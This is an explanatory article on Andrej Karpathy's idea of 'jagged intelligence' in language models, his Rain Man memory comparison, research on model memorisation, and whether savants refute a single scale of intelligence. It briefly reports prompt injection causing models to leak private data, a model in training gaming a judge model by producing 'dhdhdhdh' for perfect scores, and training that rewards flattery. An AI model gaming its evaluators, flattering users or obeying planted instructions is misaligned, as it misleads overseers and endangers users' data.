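# Savants, "people spirits" and jagged intelligence: Andrej Karpathy's comparison for language models

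## What Karpathy said about people spirits and Rain Man

Jagged intelligence is a term in artificial intelligence for a system that does very well at some tasks people find hard and fails at some they find easy. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy introduced it in 2024 to describe large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. He used the term again in a talk in June 2025, where he also called these models "people spirits" and likened their memory to that of the autistic savant in the film *Rain Man*. A savant is a person with a developmental disability or a brain injury who has an outstanding skill that contrasts sharply with their other abilities. Karpathy's comparison with *Rain Man* concerned only memory. It could also be used to argue that intelligence has no single scale, but he did not make that argument in the talk.

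Karpathy was a founding member of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, and later directed AI at Tesla, where he led the computer vision team behind its Autopilot driving system. In May 2026 he joined Anthropic, the maker of Claude, on the team that runs the first and largest stage of training, according to Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (2026).

### Tokens, weights and context windows

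A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called weights. Its basic task is to predict the next token, a chunk of text, often part of a word, that the model reads and writes as one unit. Given a passage, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. A program picks one, usually with some element of chance, adds it to the passage and runs the model again for the next token.

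Developers train a model on a vast body of text, much of it from the internet, and adjust its weights so that the token that came next in the text gets a higher probability. They then train the model further to answer questions and carry out tasks. After that the weights normally stay fixed, and whatever a user types goes into the context window, which is the text the model can take into account at one time. A model therefore has two different stores of information, its weights and its context window, and Karpathy spoke of both as memory.

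### The psychology part of the talk

Karpathy (2025) gave the talk, *Software Is Changing (Again)*, on 17 June 2025 at AI Startup School, an event in San Francisco that the start-up investor Y Combinator held for an audience of mostly students. Most of it was about software. He argued that a request in plain English now works as a kind of computer program, and he compared language models with electricity grids, chip factories and, at greatest length, operating systems. He then said that before programming these models, one has to spend some time thinking about what they are, and that he likes to do this by talking about their psychology.

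Karpathy thinks of language models as "people spirits", or "stochastic simulations of people". They are stochastic because chance plays a part in picking each token. The simulator is a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, and Karpathy stressed that it runs mechanically, token after token, with almost the same amount of computation for each. He said that a human-like psychology emerges because developers fit the transformer to text that people wrote. The phrase therefore refers to a statistical imitation of the people whose writing went into the training data, which may resemble them in some respects and not in others. From October 2025 he mostly said "ghosts" instead.

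Karpathy listed memory first. He said language models can recall far more than any individual because they have read so much. This reminded him of *Rain Man*, in which Dustin Hoffman plays a savant with "almost perfect memory" who can read a phone book and retain the names and numbers. Models, he said, can also easily remember SHA hashes, which are long, random-looking strings of letters and digits that identify computer files. He called such abilities superpowers, then turned to what he called cognitive deficits, none of which he connected with the film.

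The first weakness Karpathy listed was hallucination, when models make things up. He tied it to a weak "internal model of self-knowledge", meaning roughly that a model lacks a good record of what it does and doesn't know. He added that this had improved but was not yet good enough.

Karpathy then discussed jagged intelligence. He said that models are superhuman at some kinds of problem solving but also make "mistakes that basically no human will make". He gave two examples that were already famous, in which models had insisted that 9.11 is greater than 9.9 and that "strawberry" contains two r's (it has three). He described these as rough edges that a user can trip on.

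Karpathy next said that language models have something like anterograde amnesia, an inability to form new lasting memories. A new colleague gradually learns how the organisation runs, consolidates that knowledge during sleep and becomes an expert over time, but language models do not do this by themselves. Their context window is a working memory that somebody has to fill on purpose. He recommended two other films, *Memento* and *50 First Dates*, whose main characters, as he put it, have fixed weights and lose the contents of their context windows every morning.

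Karpathy had already proposed a remedy, which he called "system prompt learning", in posts reproduced in Wang (2025), *Andrej Karpathy on Software 3.0*. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions at the start of the context window. Karpathy wrote that existing training methods change the weights, whereas a lot of human learning feels more like taking notes. A person runs into a problem, works something out and remembers in explicit words what to try next time. A model could write such notes for itself and read them later. He regarded ChatGPT's memory feature as a crude first version. He left open how knowledge would move from the notes into the weights.

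The last deficit Karpathy listed was gullibility. In an attack called prompt injection, someone plants instructions in text that a model will read, such as a web page or an email, and the model may follow them and give away private data.

### The scenes in the film

In *Rain Man* (1988), Tom Cruise plays Charlie Babbitt, a car dealer whose father has left most of a $3 million estate for the benefit of Raymond (Hoffman), a brother Charlie did not know he had. Charlie takes Raymond from the institution where he lives, hoping to get half the money. Kim Peek, a real memory savant, heavily influenced the character of Raymond, according to Scientific American's *Where do Savant Skills Come From?*.

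The phone book Karpathy mentions comes from a hotel in Cincinnati. Filmsite's *Rain Man (1988)* describes Raymond sitting up at night, memorising the directory by flashlight. In a diner the next day, he sees the name tag of a waitress, Sally Dibbs, and recalls her telephone number. When a box of toothpicks then spills on the floor, he counts 246 at a glance.

The *Rain Man* comparison illustrates well how much a model can hold, but not how the information gets in. Raymond reads something once in the evening and knows it permanently by morning, which a model with fixed weights cannot do. It could give Sally Dibbs's number only if the directory had been in its training data or was in its context window at that moment. Karpathy needed *Memento* to illustrate this limitation because Raymond's memory does not have it.

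A later scene, which Karpathy did not mention, comes closer to jagged intelligence. Charlie takes Raymond to a small-town doctor, who tests him on arithmetic, with a calculator to check the answers. In the dialogue given by IMDb's *Rain Man (1988)*, Raymond correctly answers 38,376 for 312 times 123, 5,359,262 for 4,343 times 1,234, and 46.15192304 for the square root of 2,130. Charlie says his brother should work for NASA. The doctor then asks how much of a dollar would be left after spending 50 cents. Raymond says "About seventy," and Charlie drops the NASA idea. Raymond also fails to estimate the price of a candy bar, according to Shmoop's *Rain Man Scene 29 Summary*.

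This supports a fuller comparison than the one Karpathy drew. He took from the film a man with enormous recall. The man the doctor meets is also uneven within a single subject, arithmetic. He works out a square root to eight decimal places, then gets wrong a subtraction that a young child could do. A model that solves difficult mathematics problems but puts 9.11 above 9.9 shows the same pattern. Charlie hears three right answers to hard questions and assumes that the answers to easy ones will be right too. People naturally assume this about each other, but it is risky to assume it about a language model.

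The parallel is not exact. Earlier in the film the head of the institution, Dr. Bruner, tells Charlie that Raymond "doesn't understand the concept of money", a line that Movie Mistakes' *Rain Man (1988)* also records. If so, Raymond has trouble with dollars and prices rather than subtraction, whereas the models that misjudged 9.11 and 9.9 made errors with bare numbers. The scene is also fiction, so it can illustrate a pattern but cannot show that real savants have it. Nor does it fit Karpathy's description of jagged errors as ones that basically no human would make, since Raymond is a human character.

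### Where "jagged intelligence" came from

The term "jagged intelligence" is almost a year older than the talk. Garson O'Toole, who researches the origins of phrases, reported in *Phrase* (2026), written for the American Dialect Society's mailing list, that Karpathy published a post headed "Jagged Intelligence" on 25 July 2024 and presented the term as his own. He used it for the "strange, unintuitive" fact that the best language models could solve complex mathematics problems and still struggle with what he called very dumb ones. His example, from two days earlier, was the comparison of 9.11 with 9.9.

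Three minutes later Ethan Mollick, a management professor at the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania, replied that he and his colleagues had already written about a "jagged frontier" of AI. He linked to a 2023 paper he wrote with Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and seven others, based partly on an experiment with knowledge workers. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* describes an irregular boundary between tasks that AI does easily and tasks that seem about as difficult but lie beyond it. At 2:13 Karpathy cheerfully answered that this was just what he meant, and that he now doubted himself and might have come across it before. O'Toole concludes that the paper probably inspired Karpathy's term. That is plausible, but Karpathy's uncertain recollection is the only direct evidence for it.

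The two phrases describe much the same observation. Mollick and his colleagues mapped tasks to learn where AI helps people at work, while Karpathy described the system itself by comparing it with people. In the longer passage of his post that Wang reproduced, Karpathy wrote that some things work extremely well "by human standards" while others fail catastrophically by the same standards, and that it is not always obvious which will be which. In humans, by contrast, he thought that many kinds of knowledge and problem-solving ability are "highly correlated" and improve together from birth to adulthood.

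That last remark makes it harder to cite Karpathy against a single scale of intelligence, because he took human abilities to rise and fall together, roughly as believers in a single scale do, and presented language models as the exception. The quoted post does not mention savants. Karpathy also did not think the unevenness was permanent. He wrote that these issues were probably not fundamental and that the biggest missing piece was "cognitive self-knowledge", which would require better training methods than having a model imitate human-written answers on a large scale. In the meantime, he advised people to use models for what they are good at, look out for jagged edges and "keep a human in the loop".

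### What he told developers to do

In the talk, Karpathy applied that advice to product design. He had described language models as superhuman but with a set of deficits, and he asked how to work around the deficits while still benefiting from the powers. His answer was partial autonomy, in which a model does much of the work in a piece of software while a person steers and checks it.

His main example was Cursor, a program for writing code with language models. It shows the model's proposed deletions in red and additions in green, so a programmer can check them at a glance and accept or reject them with a keystroke. It also has what Karpathy called an autonomy slider, which the user sets to suit the difficulty of the task. At the lowest setting, the model only completes the line the programmer is typing. At successively higher settings, it can change a selected passage, a whole file, or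 anything in the project.

Karpathy described the work as a loop in which the model generates and the person verifies, and he wanted the loop to run quickly. One way to speed it up is to make checking easier. He cared about the red and green display because looking at a picture takes less effort than reading text. The other way is to "keep the AI on the leash". A model can produce a thousand lines of code in an instant, but he remains the bottleneck because he still has to make sure that the code does the right thing and has no bugs or security holes. In his own work he therefore asked for one small, concrete change at a time. He also recommended precise requests, because a vague one tends to fail the check, and the user then has to repeat the loop.

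The advice makes sense because jagged errors also turn up on tasks that look trivial. A user who checks only the tasks that look hard would miss them.

Self-driving cars had made him cautious as well. In 2013 a friend at Waymo, Google's self-driving car project, took him on a half-hour ride around Palo Alto in which nobody had to intervene, and he thought the technology was about to arrive. Twelve years later engineers were still working on it. One successful demonstration doesn't show that a product will work every time, as it must. When people called 2025 the year of agents, meaning AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, Karpathy preferred to speak of the decade of agents. For the present he advised developers to build fewer Iron Man robots and more Iron Man suits, which extend what the wearer can do.

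Karpathy's advice about small steps became outdated sooner than the observation behind it. *Karpathy：全球见过AI真实能力的，只有5000人* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 夕小瑶科技说, describes how his habits changed. In October 2025 he still dismissed many agent products as slop. By March 2026 he had largely stopped writing code by hand and was giving most of the work to agents. Yet in October 2026 he listed uneven ability among the reasons people's experiences of AI differ so much: the same model can resemble an experienced PhD at one moment and a ten-year-old at the next.

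## Why a language model recalls so much and still fails simple tasks

Next-token training changes a language model's weights but doesn't store a copy of the text. A sentence that appears once changes the weights very slightly, and later text may undo that change. But when a sentence appears thousands of times, like a Bible verse or the standard wording of a software licence, it pushes the weights the same way each time, until the model can recite it.

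### How much fits in the weights

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured how much a model can memorise. They used compression rather than counting recitations, because a model can produce a correct text without having stored it. A model that has learned arithmetic, for example, can work out a sum it never saw. If a model gives the next token a probability p, a computer can encode that token in −log₂(p) bits, so a token with a one-in-two chance takes one bit and a token with a one-in-1,024 chance takes ten. A model has memorised a text to the extent that it lets the text be encoded in fewer bits than general knowledge of such texts would allow.

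To measure memorization separately from general knowledge, researchers trained models on random strings, which have no patterns to learn. Each string had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, which is 11 bits per token and 704 bits per string. After training, they calculated how many bits were needed to encode the strings with the model's help, and counted the reduction as memorization. They repeated this with larger sets of strings until the reduction stopped growing. Across models of 100,000 to 20 million parameters (here, weights), the limit was about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each weight in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83.

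Their introduction mentions a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text. Applying the estimate to that model gives:

8 billion × 3.6 bits = 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes

28.8 billion bits ÷ 15 trillion tokens ≈ 0.002 bits per token

That is one bit for every 520 tokens or so, and one bit is enough to record the answer to a single yes-or-no question. The calculation is an extrapolation, since this model is 400 times the size of the largest one in the random-string experiment. The figure per parameter also depends on the method. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites it alongside an earlier estimate of about 2 bits, based on made-up facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only about 0.8 bits for small models that learned random labels. At 0.8 bits per parameter, the model would have room for only about 0.0004 bits per token.

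Karpathy's phone book comparison holds for storage capacity but not for speed of learning. A random seven-digit number takes about 23 bits, so 28.8 billion bits could hold more than a billion of them, not counting the names. The Cincinnati directory would fit easily. But Raymond needs only one reading, while a model in training retains almost nothing from an average page and needs repetition to retain more. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites an estimate that storing every fact in Wikidata, a large public database, would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data.

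### Hazy recollection

Karpathy described this kind of memory much more modestly in October 2025, four months after the talk. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, that knowledge in the weights is only a "hazy recollection" of the training text, like something a person read a year ago. But a model can use the text in its context window directly. He said that a model's answers about a book are often roughly correct, and get much better if you paste in the chapter.

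Patel had just estimated that a 70-billion-parameter model stores 0.07 bits of information per token. He seems to have counted all 16 bits that a computer usually uses to store a weight. At 3.6 usable bits per weight, the figure would be about 0.017, which supports Karpathy's point more strongly.

Later in the same conversation, though, Karpathy called models "extremely good at memorization". He said a model can recite a random sequence, such as a hash, after training on it only once or twice, and that no person could do this after reading one. The two descriptions are compatible. A typical hash carries 256 bits, a tiny part of the model's capacity, and a model that has just trained on one may well reproduce it, but retaining it through trillions of further tokens is much harder.

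Karpathy considers a language model's talent for recall a handicap. He argued that people are poor at memorising and so have to look for general patterns. A model in training picks up both knowledge and procedures for solving problems, and he thinks it relies too much on the knowledge, especially when a task departs from what is common on the internet. He would like to remove most of the knowledge and keep what he calls a "cognitive core", which might need only a billion parameters and would look up facts it lacked.

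Karpathy's example was nanochat, a compact program he had just written for building a chatbot. It trains on eight processors at once, which programmers normally synchronize with a ready-made component. Karpathy had written his own routine for this, but the coding models kept suggesting the standard one. He blamed the models' "too much memory" of the usual approach.

This was one programmer's experience, and part of it soon became outdated. At an event held by the investment firm Sequoia Capital in April 2026, Karpathy said that since December the models' code mostly "just came out fine". But in the transcript, Sequoia Capital's *Andrej Karpathy* (2026), he complained that models still could not reduce a program for training language models to its simplest form, another task that requires code unlike most code on the internet.

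When Morris and colleagues trained models on ordinary text, the models memorised individual samples until they reached capacity and only then began to generalise. One explanation the researchers offer is that a full model has to share information between samples, which fits Karpathy's view that a poor memory forces a learner to find patterns. But a model with 0.002 bits per token already has far too little capacity to store everything separately. If memory still hinders it, the most likely cause is material that the internet repeats constantly, such as the standard way to synchronise eight processors.

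### Letters, decimals and a car wash

The miscounted r's in "strawberry" have a simpler cause. Before a model processes any text, a program called a tokeniser cuts it into tokens and replaces each with a number. It might cut "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry". The model receives three numbers, which don't show the letters in each piece. It can learn the spelling only indirectly, from training text that spells words out. To count the r's, the model has to recall how each piece is spelled and add them up, perhaps all in the step that produces the answer. If it first writes the word with spaces between the letters, each letter usually becomes a separate token and the count is much easier.

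The comparison of 9.11 with 9.9 is also awkward because the order depends on context. As a decimal, 9.9 is larger, but 9.11 comes after 9.9 in software versions, numbered sections and Bible verses, and the training text contains all of these. In October 2024 the research organisation Transluce examined the inside of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, as it wrongly judged 9.11 to be larger than 9.8. Some of the active units in the network were associated with Bible verses and with the attacks of 11 September. When the researchers switched off such units, the model could give the right answer. This is good evidence about one model, now old, but other models may have made the error for other reasons.

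By April 2026 Karpathy thought developers had patched the strawberry problem, and he had a new favourite example. Someone wants to wash their car at a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to drive or walk. Models told them to walk because it was so close. He found it insane that Opus 4.7, then a leading Anthropic model, could reorganise 100,000 lines of code or find unknown security holes and still give this advice.

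Tokens don't explain this failure. The right answer depends on the unstated fact that the car has to be there too. Most advice about such short distances concerns people who only need to get themselves somewhere, and for them walking is sensible. A model that follows this common pattern will go wrong. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has traced the error inside a model the way Transluce did with the decimals, and Karpathy called it a mystery.

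Which model gave the answer also matters. Karpathy linked the car wash mistake to ChatGPT's voice mode in posts in April and October 2026, which the Chinese outlet AI寒武纪 summarised in *刚刚，Karpathy警告* (2026). The programmer Simon Willison (2026) points out that voice mode runs on a much older and weaker model. A video of voice mode failing is therefore poor evidence about the best systems, although Karpathy's remark about Opus 4.7 suggests that they had the problem too.

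### Karpathy's explanation of the unevenness

Over the year after October 2025, Karpathy developed a more general explanation, starting with the role of imitation. *Animals vs Ghosts* (Karpathy, 2025) responds to Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for what it does. Sutton wants machines to learn from experience, as animals do. Karpathy replied that animals do not start from nothing. A zebra can run within minutes of birth because evolution has already shaped its brain. Developers cannot rerun evolution, so they train models to imitate internet text instead, which he called "our crappy evolution". The result is a "ghost", a statistical distillation of human documents with some further training on top. He suggested that ghosts might relate to animals as planes do to birds.

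Karpathy's later essay *The space of minds* explains why such a system would be uneven. An animal can die if it fails at any of the many tasks it faces, so evolution favours general ability. A model faces no such penalty for miscounting the letters in "strawberry", and its abilities depend much more on which tasks its developers happened to train it on. Companies also test versions of a model on large numbers of users and keep the versions that bring people back, which Karpathy thinks encourages flattery. He calls the overall process "commercial evolution".

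Of the causes Karpathy gives, verifiable rewards best explain the peaks. These are training signals that a program can check automatically. As Karpathy had described the method to Patel, a model makes perhaps hundreds of attempts at a mathematics problem, and a program compares the final answers with the correct one. Training then makes every token in the successful attempts more likely, including any mistaken steps. Karpathy called this "sucking supervision through a straw", because a long attempt produces only one signal, whether its final answer was right. But that signal is reliable, so developers can repeat the process many times.

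Most writing and advice has no answer key. Developers can have another model judge the answers, but the model in training may then learn to produce bad answers that the judge scores highly. Karpathy recalled a case in which scores suddenly became perfect. The answers began normally and then turned into "dhdhdhdh", which the judge gave full marks.

In *2025 LLM Year in Review*, Karpathy (2025) credited most of that year's progress to training with verifiable rewards. Models learned to break problems into intermediate calculations, and their abilities rose sharply in mathematics, programming and nearby fields. This training method also made him distrust benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models. A benchmark needs answers that a program can check, so developers can easily build similar exercises and train models on them. Scores then rise on the benchmark and similar tasks, perhaps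 without much improvement elsewhere.

By the Sequoia event, which Sequoia Capital's *AI Ascent 2026* (2026) dates to 20 April, Karpathy had decided that verifiability was not enough. A task also has to be one that "labs care" about. His example was chess, which improved a lot between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Many people took this for a general advance in ability, but he said OpenAI had added a huge amount of chess data to the training text. Karpathy (2026), in *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*, posted a rough formula, in a text that a model wrote and he read through:

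capability spike ≈ verifiability × training attention × data coverage × economic value

The multiplication signs suggest that models will lag on any task that scores near zero on even one factor, but Karpathy gave no units or measurements. He restated the idea more simply in his October 2026 post, writing that models are strongest where work is digital, verifiable and commercially valuable. Companies earn little from casual conversation, so they put less effort into it.

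This explanation fits what users see, and Karpathy has worked at the companies he describes. But it is hard for outsiders to test, because companies rarely publish what they train on. Without that information, one can explain any strength or weakness by assuming that developers did or did not care about it.

### A model that could solve only the hard puzzles

In *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, Bhatia (2026) avoided this problem by training a small model himself, so he knew everything in its training data. He used the 15 puzzle, in which a player slides 15 numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid until they are in order. He wrote each puzzle as a sentence in a language with 17 tokens, one for each tile, one for the empty square and one for the end of the game. The first 16 tokens gave the starting board, and each later token named the next tile to move.

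Bhatia trained a transformer to predict the next token in a conventional algorithm's solutions to a million random puzzle boards. He then tested it on 3,000 new random boards. It matched the algorithm's moves exactly on 2,996, solved two by a different route and failed on two. It had not memorised the answers, because the training boards were only 0.00001 per cent of the puzzle's more than ten trillion possible arrangements.

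He next gave it a board one move from completion. The model made a few wrong moves and then tried to slide a tile that could not move. It also failed on a board that was already solved, where it only had to end the game. It gave its first wrong moves a probability of over 97 per cent, so its confidence did not show that they were wrong.

The cause was the choice of training boards. Random boards are nearly always well scrambled. Only about one in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so a million of them would probably include none. Every solution the model trained on passed through a nearly finished board, so the model had seen such positions a million times, but only after a long list of moves. It had learned to continue that kind of record extremely well without learning that the game is over when the tiles are in order.

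The experiment involved no verifiable rewards, users or revenue. Imitating unevenly distributed examples was enough to make the model's ability jagged, which supports the first step in Karpathy's explanation and shows that the later steps are not always necessary. The model was tiny by current standards and trained only on this puzzle, so we can't tell from this result how often a large model fails in the same way.

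### Whether developers can patch the gaps

Karpathy wrote in 2024 that jagged errors were probably not fundamental. He later complained at the Sequoia event about the clumsy code that models write, but said there was "nothing fundamental preventing it from improving" and that the labs just hadn't done it yet. He also thought developers could make almost everything verifiable to some extent. For writing, they might use a panel of models as judges, though his story about "dhdhdhdh" shows why that might be difficult.

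Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, told Patel in November 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", which he called "a very fundamental thing" (*Ilya Sutskever — We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*). Generalising means applying what one has learned to cases that differ from the examples. In *Ilya Declares the End of the Scaling Era*, Ojha recounts Sutskever's comparison between a student who memorises every trick needed to win programming contests and another who has practised much less but "has it". Sutskever thinks models resemble the contest winner, who gets good results but is less flexible. He also predicted that making models 100 times larger would help but not transform what they can do, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025).

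If Sutskever is right, fixing well-known mistakes proves little. The forum post *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs* goes further. It lists several failures and says that future success on those same tasks would provide "zero evidence" of progress towards general intelligence, because developers might have fixed them individually. Karpathy is suspicious of benchmarks himself, and so concedes much of this. He and Sutskever agree that training on a kind of task improves performance on it, but they differ over whether enough such training would eventually remove the gaps.

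Progress since then has weakened some of Sutskever's evidence. He had been puzzled that models with excellent test scores could fix one bug and introduce another. By October 2026, Karpathy was describing thousands of agents that worked together for weeks on large software projects, found security holes and advanced mathematics. A system that kept undoing its own repairs would struggle to do this. But programs can check much of this work, and Karpathy's theory predicts the fastest improvement where such checking is possible. These successes are therefore weaker evidence about fields where checking is hard.

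Bhatia's puzzle shows why Karpathy and Sutskever can disagree about the same failure. Karpathy would expect that adding plenty of nearly finished boards to the training data would fix it, and it presumably would. Sutskever could reply that a child who has learned to solve scrambled boards can see, without separate lessons, that a finished one requires no moves.

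## Whether savants show that intelligence has no single scale

Bhatia's model could solve a scrambled puzzle but not one a single move from completion. Some people have abilities almost as uneven, and psychologists were arguing about what this means long before language models existed. Some think savants show that intelligence has no single scale, because a single number could not describe a person who is both brilliant and severely disabled.

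### Who savants are

In *The savant syndrome* (2009), a review of the clinical literature, the psychiatrist Darold Treffert reports that savants' skills generally fall into five areas: music, art, mathematics, mechanical or spatial skills, and calendar calculating (naming the weekday of a given date). Some savants can work out prime numbers but can't do simple arithmetic. The skill always comes with an extraordinary memory, but that memory is "exceedingly narrow" and usually covers only the savant's special subject.

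Savant skills vary a lot in level. The most common are what Treffert calls splinter skills, such as memorising number plates or the sounds of vacuum cleaner motors. Talented savants have a more developed ability that stands out against their disability. Prodigious savants have a skill that would be spectacular in anyone, and Treffert thought fewer than 100 known prodigious savants were alive.

Nobody knows how common the condition is. The usual figure, one in ten autistic people, comes from a 1978 survey of 5,400 autistic children, in which parents reported special abilities in 531. Treffert also cites an estimate of one or two in 200, while *Veridical mapping in savant abilities, absolute pitch, and synesthesia* gives the current finding as about one in three. These estimates differ so much partly because, as Meilleur, Jelenic and Mottron (2014) note in *Prevalence of Clinically and Empirically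 Defined Talents and Strengths in Autism*, reported rates depend on the criteria for a talent. For example, a child whose parent reports an unusual gift for music may not be a prodigy by a psychiatrist's standards.

Most autistic people are not savants, even if the rate is as high as one in three. Many savants are not autistic. Treffert estimates that about half are, and that the rest have other developmental disabilities, brain injuries or brain diseases, but his figure is a rough inference from the same weak surveys. According to Scientific American's *Islands of Genius* (2003), savants' IQs are usually between 40 and 70, though some reach 114 or more.

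### Kim Peek

Kim Peek, the savant who inspired the film's Raymond, used phone books mainly for the maps in the front. He could give directions within any major American city or between any two of them. In Scientific American's *Inside the Mind of a Savant*, Treffert and Daniel Christensen, a doctor who had followed Peek since 1988, write that he read a page in eight to ten seconds, knew every American area code and zip code, and had learned 9,000 books by heart. Treffert's later review puts the number of books at more than 6,000, so the total is uncertain. Peek's memory covered at least 15 subjects, which is very unusual for a savant.

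When psychologists tested Peek in 1988, his overall IQ was 87, a little below average. But his scores on some parts of the test were in the superior range, and on others in the range of intellectual disability. The psychologists concluded that the overall figure was not a valid description of his ability.

He could not button his clothes or manage daily chores, and he had trouble explaining common proverbs. When his father asked him in a restaurant to lower his voice, he slid down in his chair. A mental age seems to describe him as badly as an IQ did. Another article, *Where do Savant Skills Come From?*, puts his reasoning and verbal comprehension at the level of a five-year-old, which is hard to reconcile with Treffert and Christensen's account. In their account, he understood much of what he had memorised, made clever puns and could identify the composer of an unfamiliar piece from its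 style.

Raymond is autistic in the film, but Peek's doctors diagnosed him with a developmental disorder "not otherwise specified" rather than autism. He was outgoing and personable. Brain scans showed he had no corpus callosum, the bundle of nerve fibres that normally connects the two halves of the brain. Some people without one have no detectable problems, so its absence alone cannot explain his abilities or his disabilities. Treffert and Christensen believed his case favoured multiple intelligences over a single general one.

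### The argument against a single scale

The argument from savants has three steps:

1. If intelligence were a single scale, anyone with great ability at a hard task would have at least ordinary ability at easier ones.
2. Savants have great ability at some hard tasks and fail at easier ones.
3. Therefore intelligence is not a single scale.

In *Frames of Mind*, first published in 1983, Howard Gardner (2011) used savants as part of his case for separate intelligences, along with evidence from child development, mental tests, prodigies and brain damage. He thought findings about the brain should decide between competing theories. *Howard Gardner, multiple intelligences and education* lists the existence of savants and prodigies among his eight signs of a separate intelligence. Another sign is that brain damage can destroy an ability while leaving others intact.

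Gardner reasoned, for example, that if an autistic child has exceptional musical talent despite other impairments, musical ability must be at least partly independent of other abilities. Education Week (1987) reported that he proposed at least seven "relatively autonomous" intelligences, including musical, linguistic, logical-mathematical and spatial ones. In a later lecture, he compared the intelligences to several computers in different parts of the brain. Into The Classroom Media's *Multiple Intelligences*, a guide to that lecture, adds that how well one computer works does not predict how well the others do. It also mentions prodigies and autistic people with "jagged cognitive profiles". Karpathy also used the word "jagged" to describe models.

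Gardner knew that unusual cases can mislead. He wrote that you can stop a radio by pulling out its plug, but this does not tell you how it works. He was discussing brain damage, but the same caution applies to savants, because an unusual brain may separate abilities that depend on each other in most people.

Writing about AI doesn't always mention savants to make this argument. Gwern (2024), in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, lists savantism among the puzzles that a theory of brains and neural networks might explain. That puzzle is about how brains learn and doesn't require a view on whether intelligence has a single scale.

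### What the general factor allows

The main evidence for a general intelligence comes from comparing many people. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman reported that children with good results on one mental test usually had good results on different ones too. He inferred that all intellectual activities share "one fundamental function (or group of functions)", in a passage quoted by Brock (2026), in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*. Psychologists call the statistical factor behind this tendency the general factor, or g. Spearman also allowed for a specific factor in each kind of task, so his theory never implied that a person would be equally good at everything:

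score = loading × g + specific part

The loading shows how strongly a test depends on g. The scores, g and the specific part are all measured in standard deviations from the average, so zero is average and −2 is lower than about 98 per cent of people.

Consider an invented savant with a g of −2, equivalent to an IQ of about 70. On a calendar test with a loading of 0.7, this person has a specific part of +4:

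0.7 × (−2) + 4 = +2.6

That score is higher than those of more than 99 per cent of people. On another test with the same loading, where the person has no special aptitude, the specific part is zero and the score is −1.4, which is lower than those of about 92 per cent of people. The same value of g is compatible with both results.

Savants refute a strict ranking of minds, in which a person who beats another at one task beats them at every task. But ordinary people refute it too, since a good chess player may sing worse than a bad one. Spearman's evidence was a correlation across a population, which allows for exceptions. For example, tall people tend to weigh more than short people, even though some tall people are thin.

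A single savant barely changes the correlation between two tests, even in a fairly small group. Two tests that each have a loading of 0.7 on g, and share nothing else, have a correlation of 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. Adding the invented savant to a group of 1,000 people with that correlation lowers it only to about 0.48. Real savants are probably rarer than one in 1,000. Treffert cites a survey of 583 facilities that found only 1.4 per 1,000 even among people with intellectual disabilities.

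This weakens the first step of the argument, which assumes that a single scale would determine a person's performance on every task. That step also assumes that everyone finds the same tasks hard. Calendar calculating looks hard because most people never practise it, while a savant may spend years practising little else. Whether one task counts as easier than another therefore depends partly on whose abilities are used as the standard.

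The formula does not explain savants, though. In the example, specific parts have a standard deviation of about 0.71, so +4 is 5.6 standard deviations above average. If specific parts followed the usual bell curve, only about one person in 90 million would have one that large, and few of those would also have a g as low as −2. Even that rare combination gives a score of only +2.6, which about one person in 200 reaches and which is far below what Treffert calls prodigious. Savant skills therefore probably have causes of their own and are not just the far end of ordinary variation.

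### Whether savant skills count as intelligence

The psychologists Nettelbeck and Young (1996) argued in *Intelligence and savant syndrome* that Gardner exaggerated the importance of savant skills and ignored clear evidence for a general factor of intelligence. They concluded that these skills "are not intelligent" and attributed savant performance to a sound but narrowly focused long-term memory and to mental processes dedicated to one ability.

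Nettelbeck and Young did not think the existing theories of general intelligence could explain savants either. They rejected Philip Vernon's theory, which arranges abilities in a hierarchy, because it did not allow for a high level of skill independent of general intelligence. Three other theories explained only some features of the syndrome. Nettelbeck and Young proposed combining two of these and adding specific aptitudes.

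Their claim that savant skills are not intelligent could make the dispute circular. If a skill doesn't count as intelligence because it is independent of g, no savant could be evidence against g. They need a separate reason to exclude savant skills, and one candidate is inflexibility. According to Treffert, Young studied 51 savants and found their skills rigid, rule-bound and lacking important aspects of creativity.

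Treffert once thought much the same, but after following some savants for nearly 30 years, he wrote, "I was wrong." The pianist Leslie Lemke, for example, began by playing back music exactly as he heard it, then improvised, and eventually composed songs. Treffert's observations make it hard to dismiss every savant skill as mechanical, but they concern a small number of exceptional people, so Young may still be right about most savants.

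The evidence therefore supports part of Gardner's claim, that some abilities can develop largely independently of general ability in unusual people. It does not show that abilities are unrelated in most people, which is what the comparison with separate computers suggests.

### Whether intelligence is a quantity at all

The psychologist Joel Michell raised a separate objection in 1997, which Brock applies to AI. Michell argued that something is a quantity only if its amounts can be ordered and added together. Length qualifies because two one-metre planks laid end to end measure two metres. He thought psychologists had started assigning numbers to mental attributes without first checking whether those attributes had this structure.

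An IQ score gives a person's position relative to a reference group. Someone with an IQ of 140 does not have twice the intelligence of someone with an IQ of 70, because the scale has no zero and nobody has defined what "twice" would mean. Brock compares this with the Mohs scale, which ranks minerals by their ability to scratch one another. Corundum is one step above topaz and about twice as hard, but diamond is one step above corundum and about four times as hard.

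This objection does not depend on savants. Even if every test ranked people in the same order, Michell could still ask whether the steps between ranks were equal amounts of anything. The invented savant's +2.6 also shows only a position relative to other people, but the formula adds and multiplies such positions as if they were amounts.

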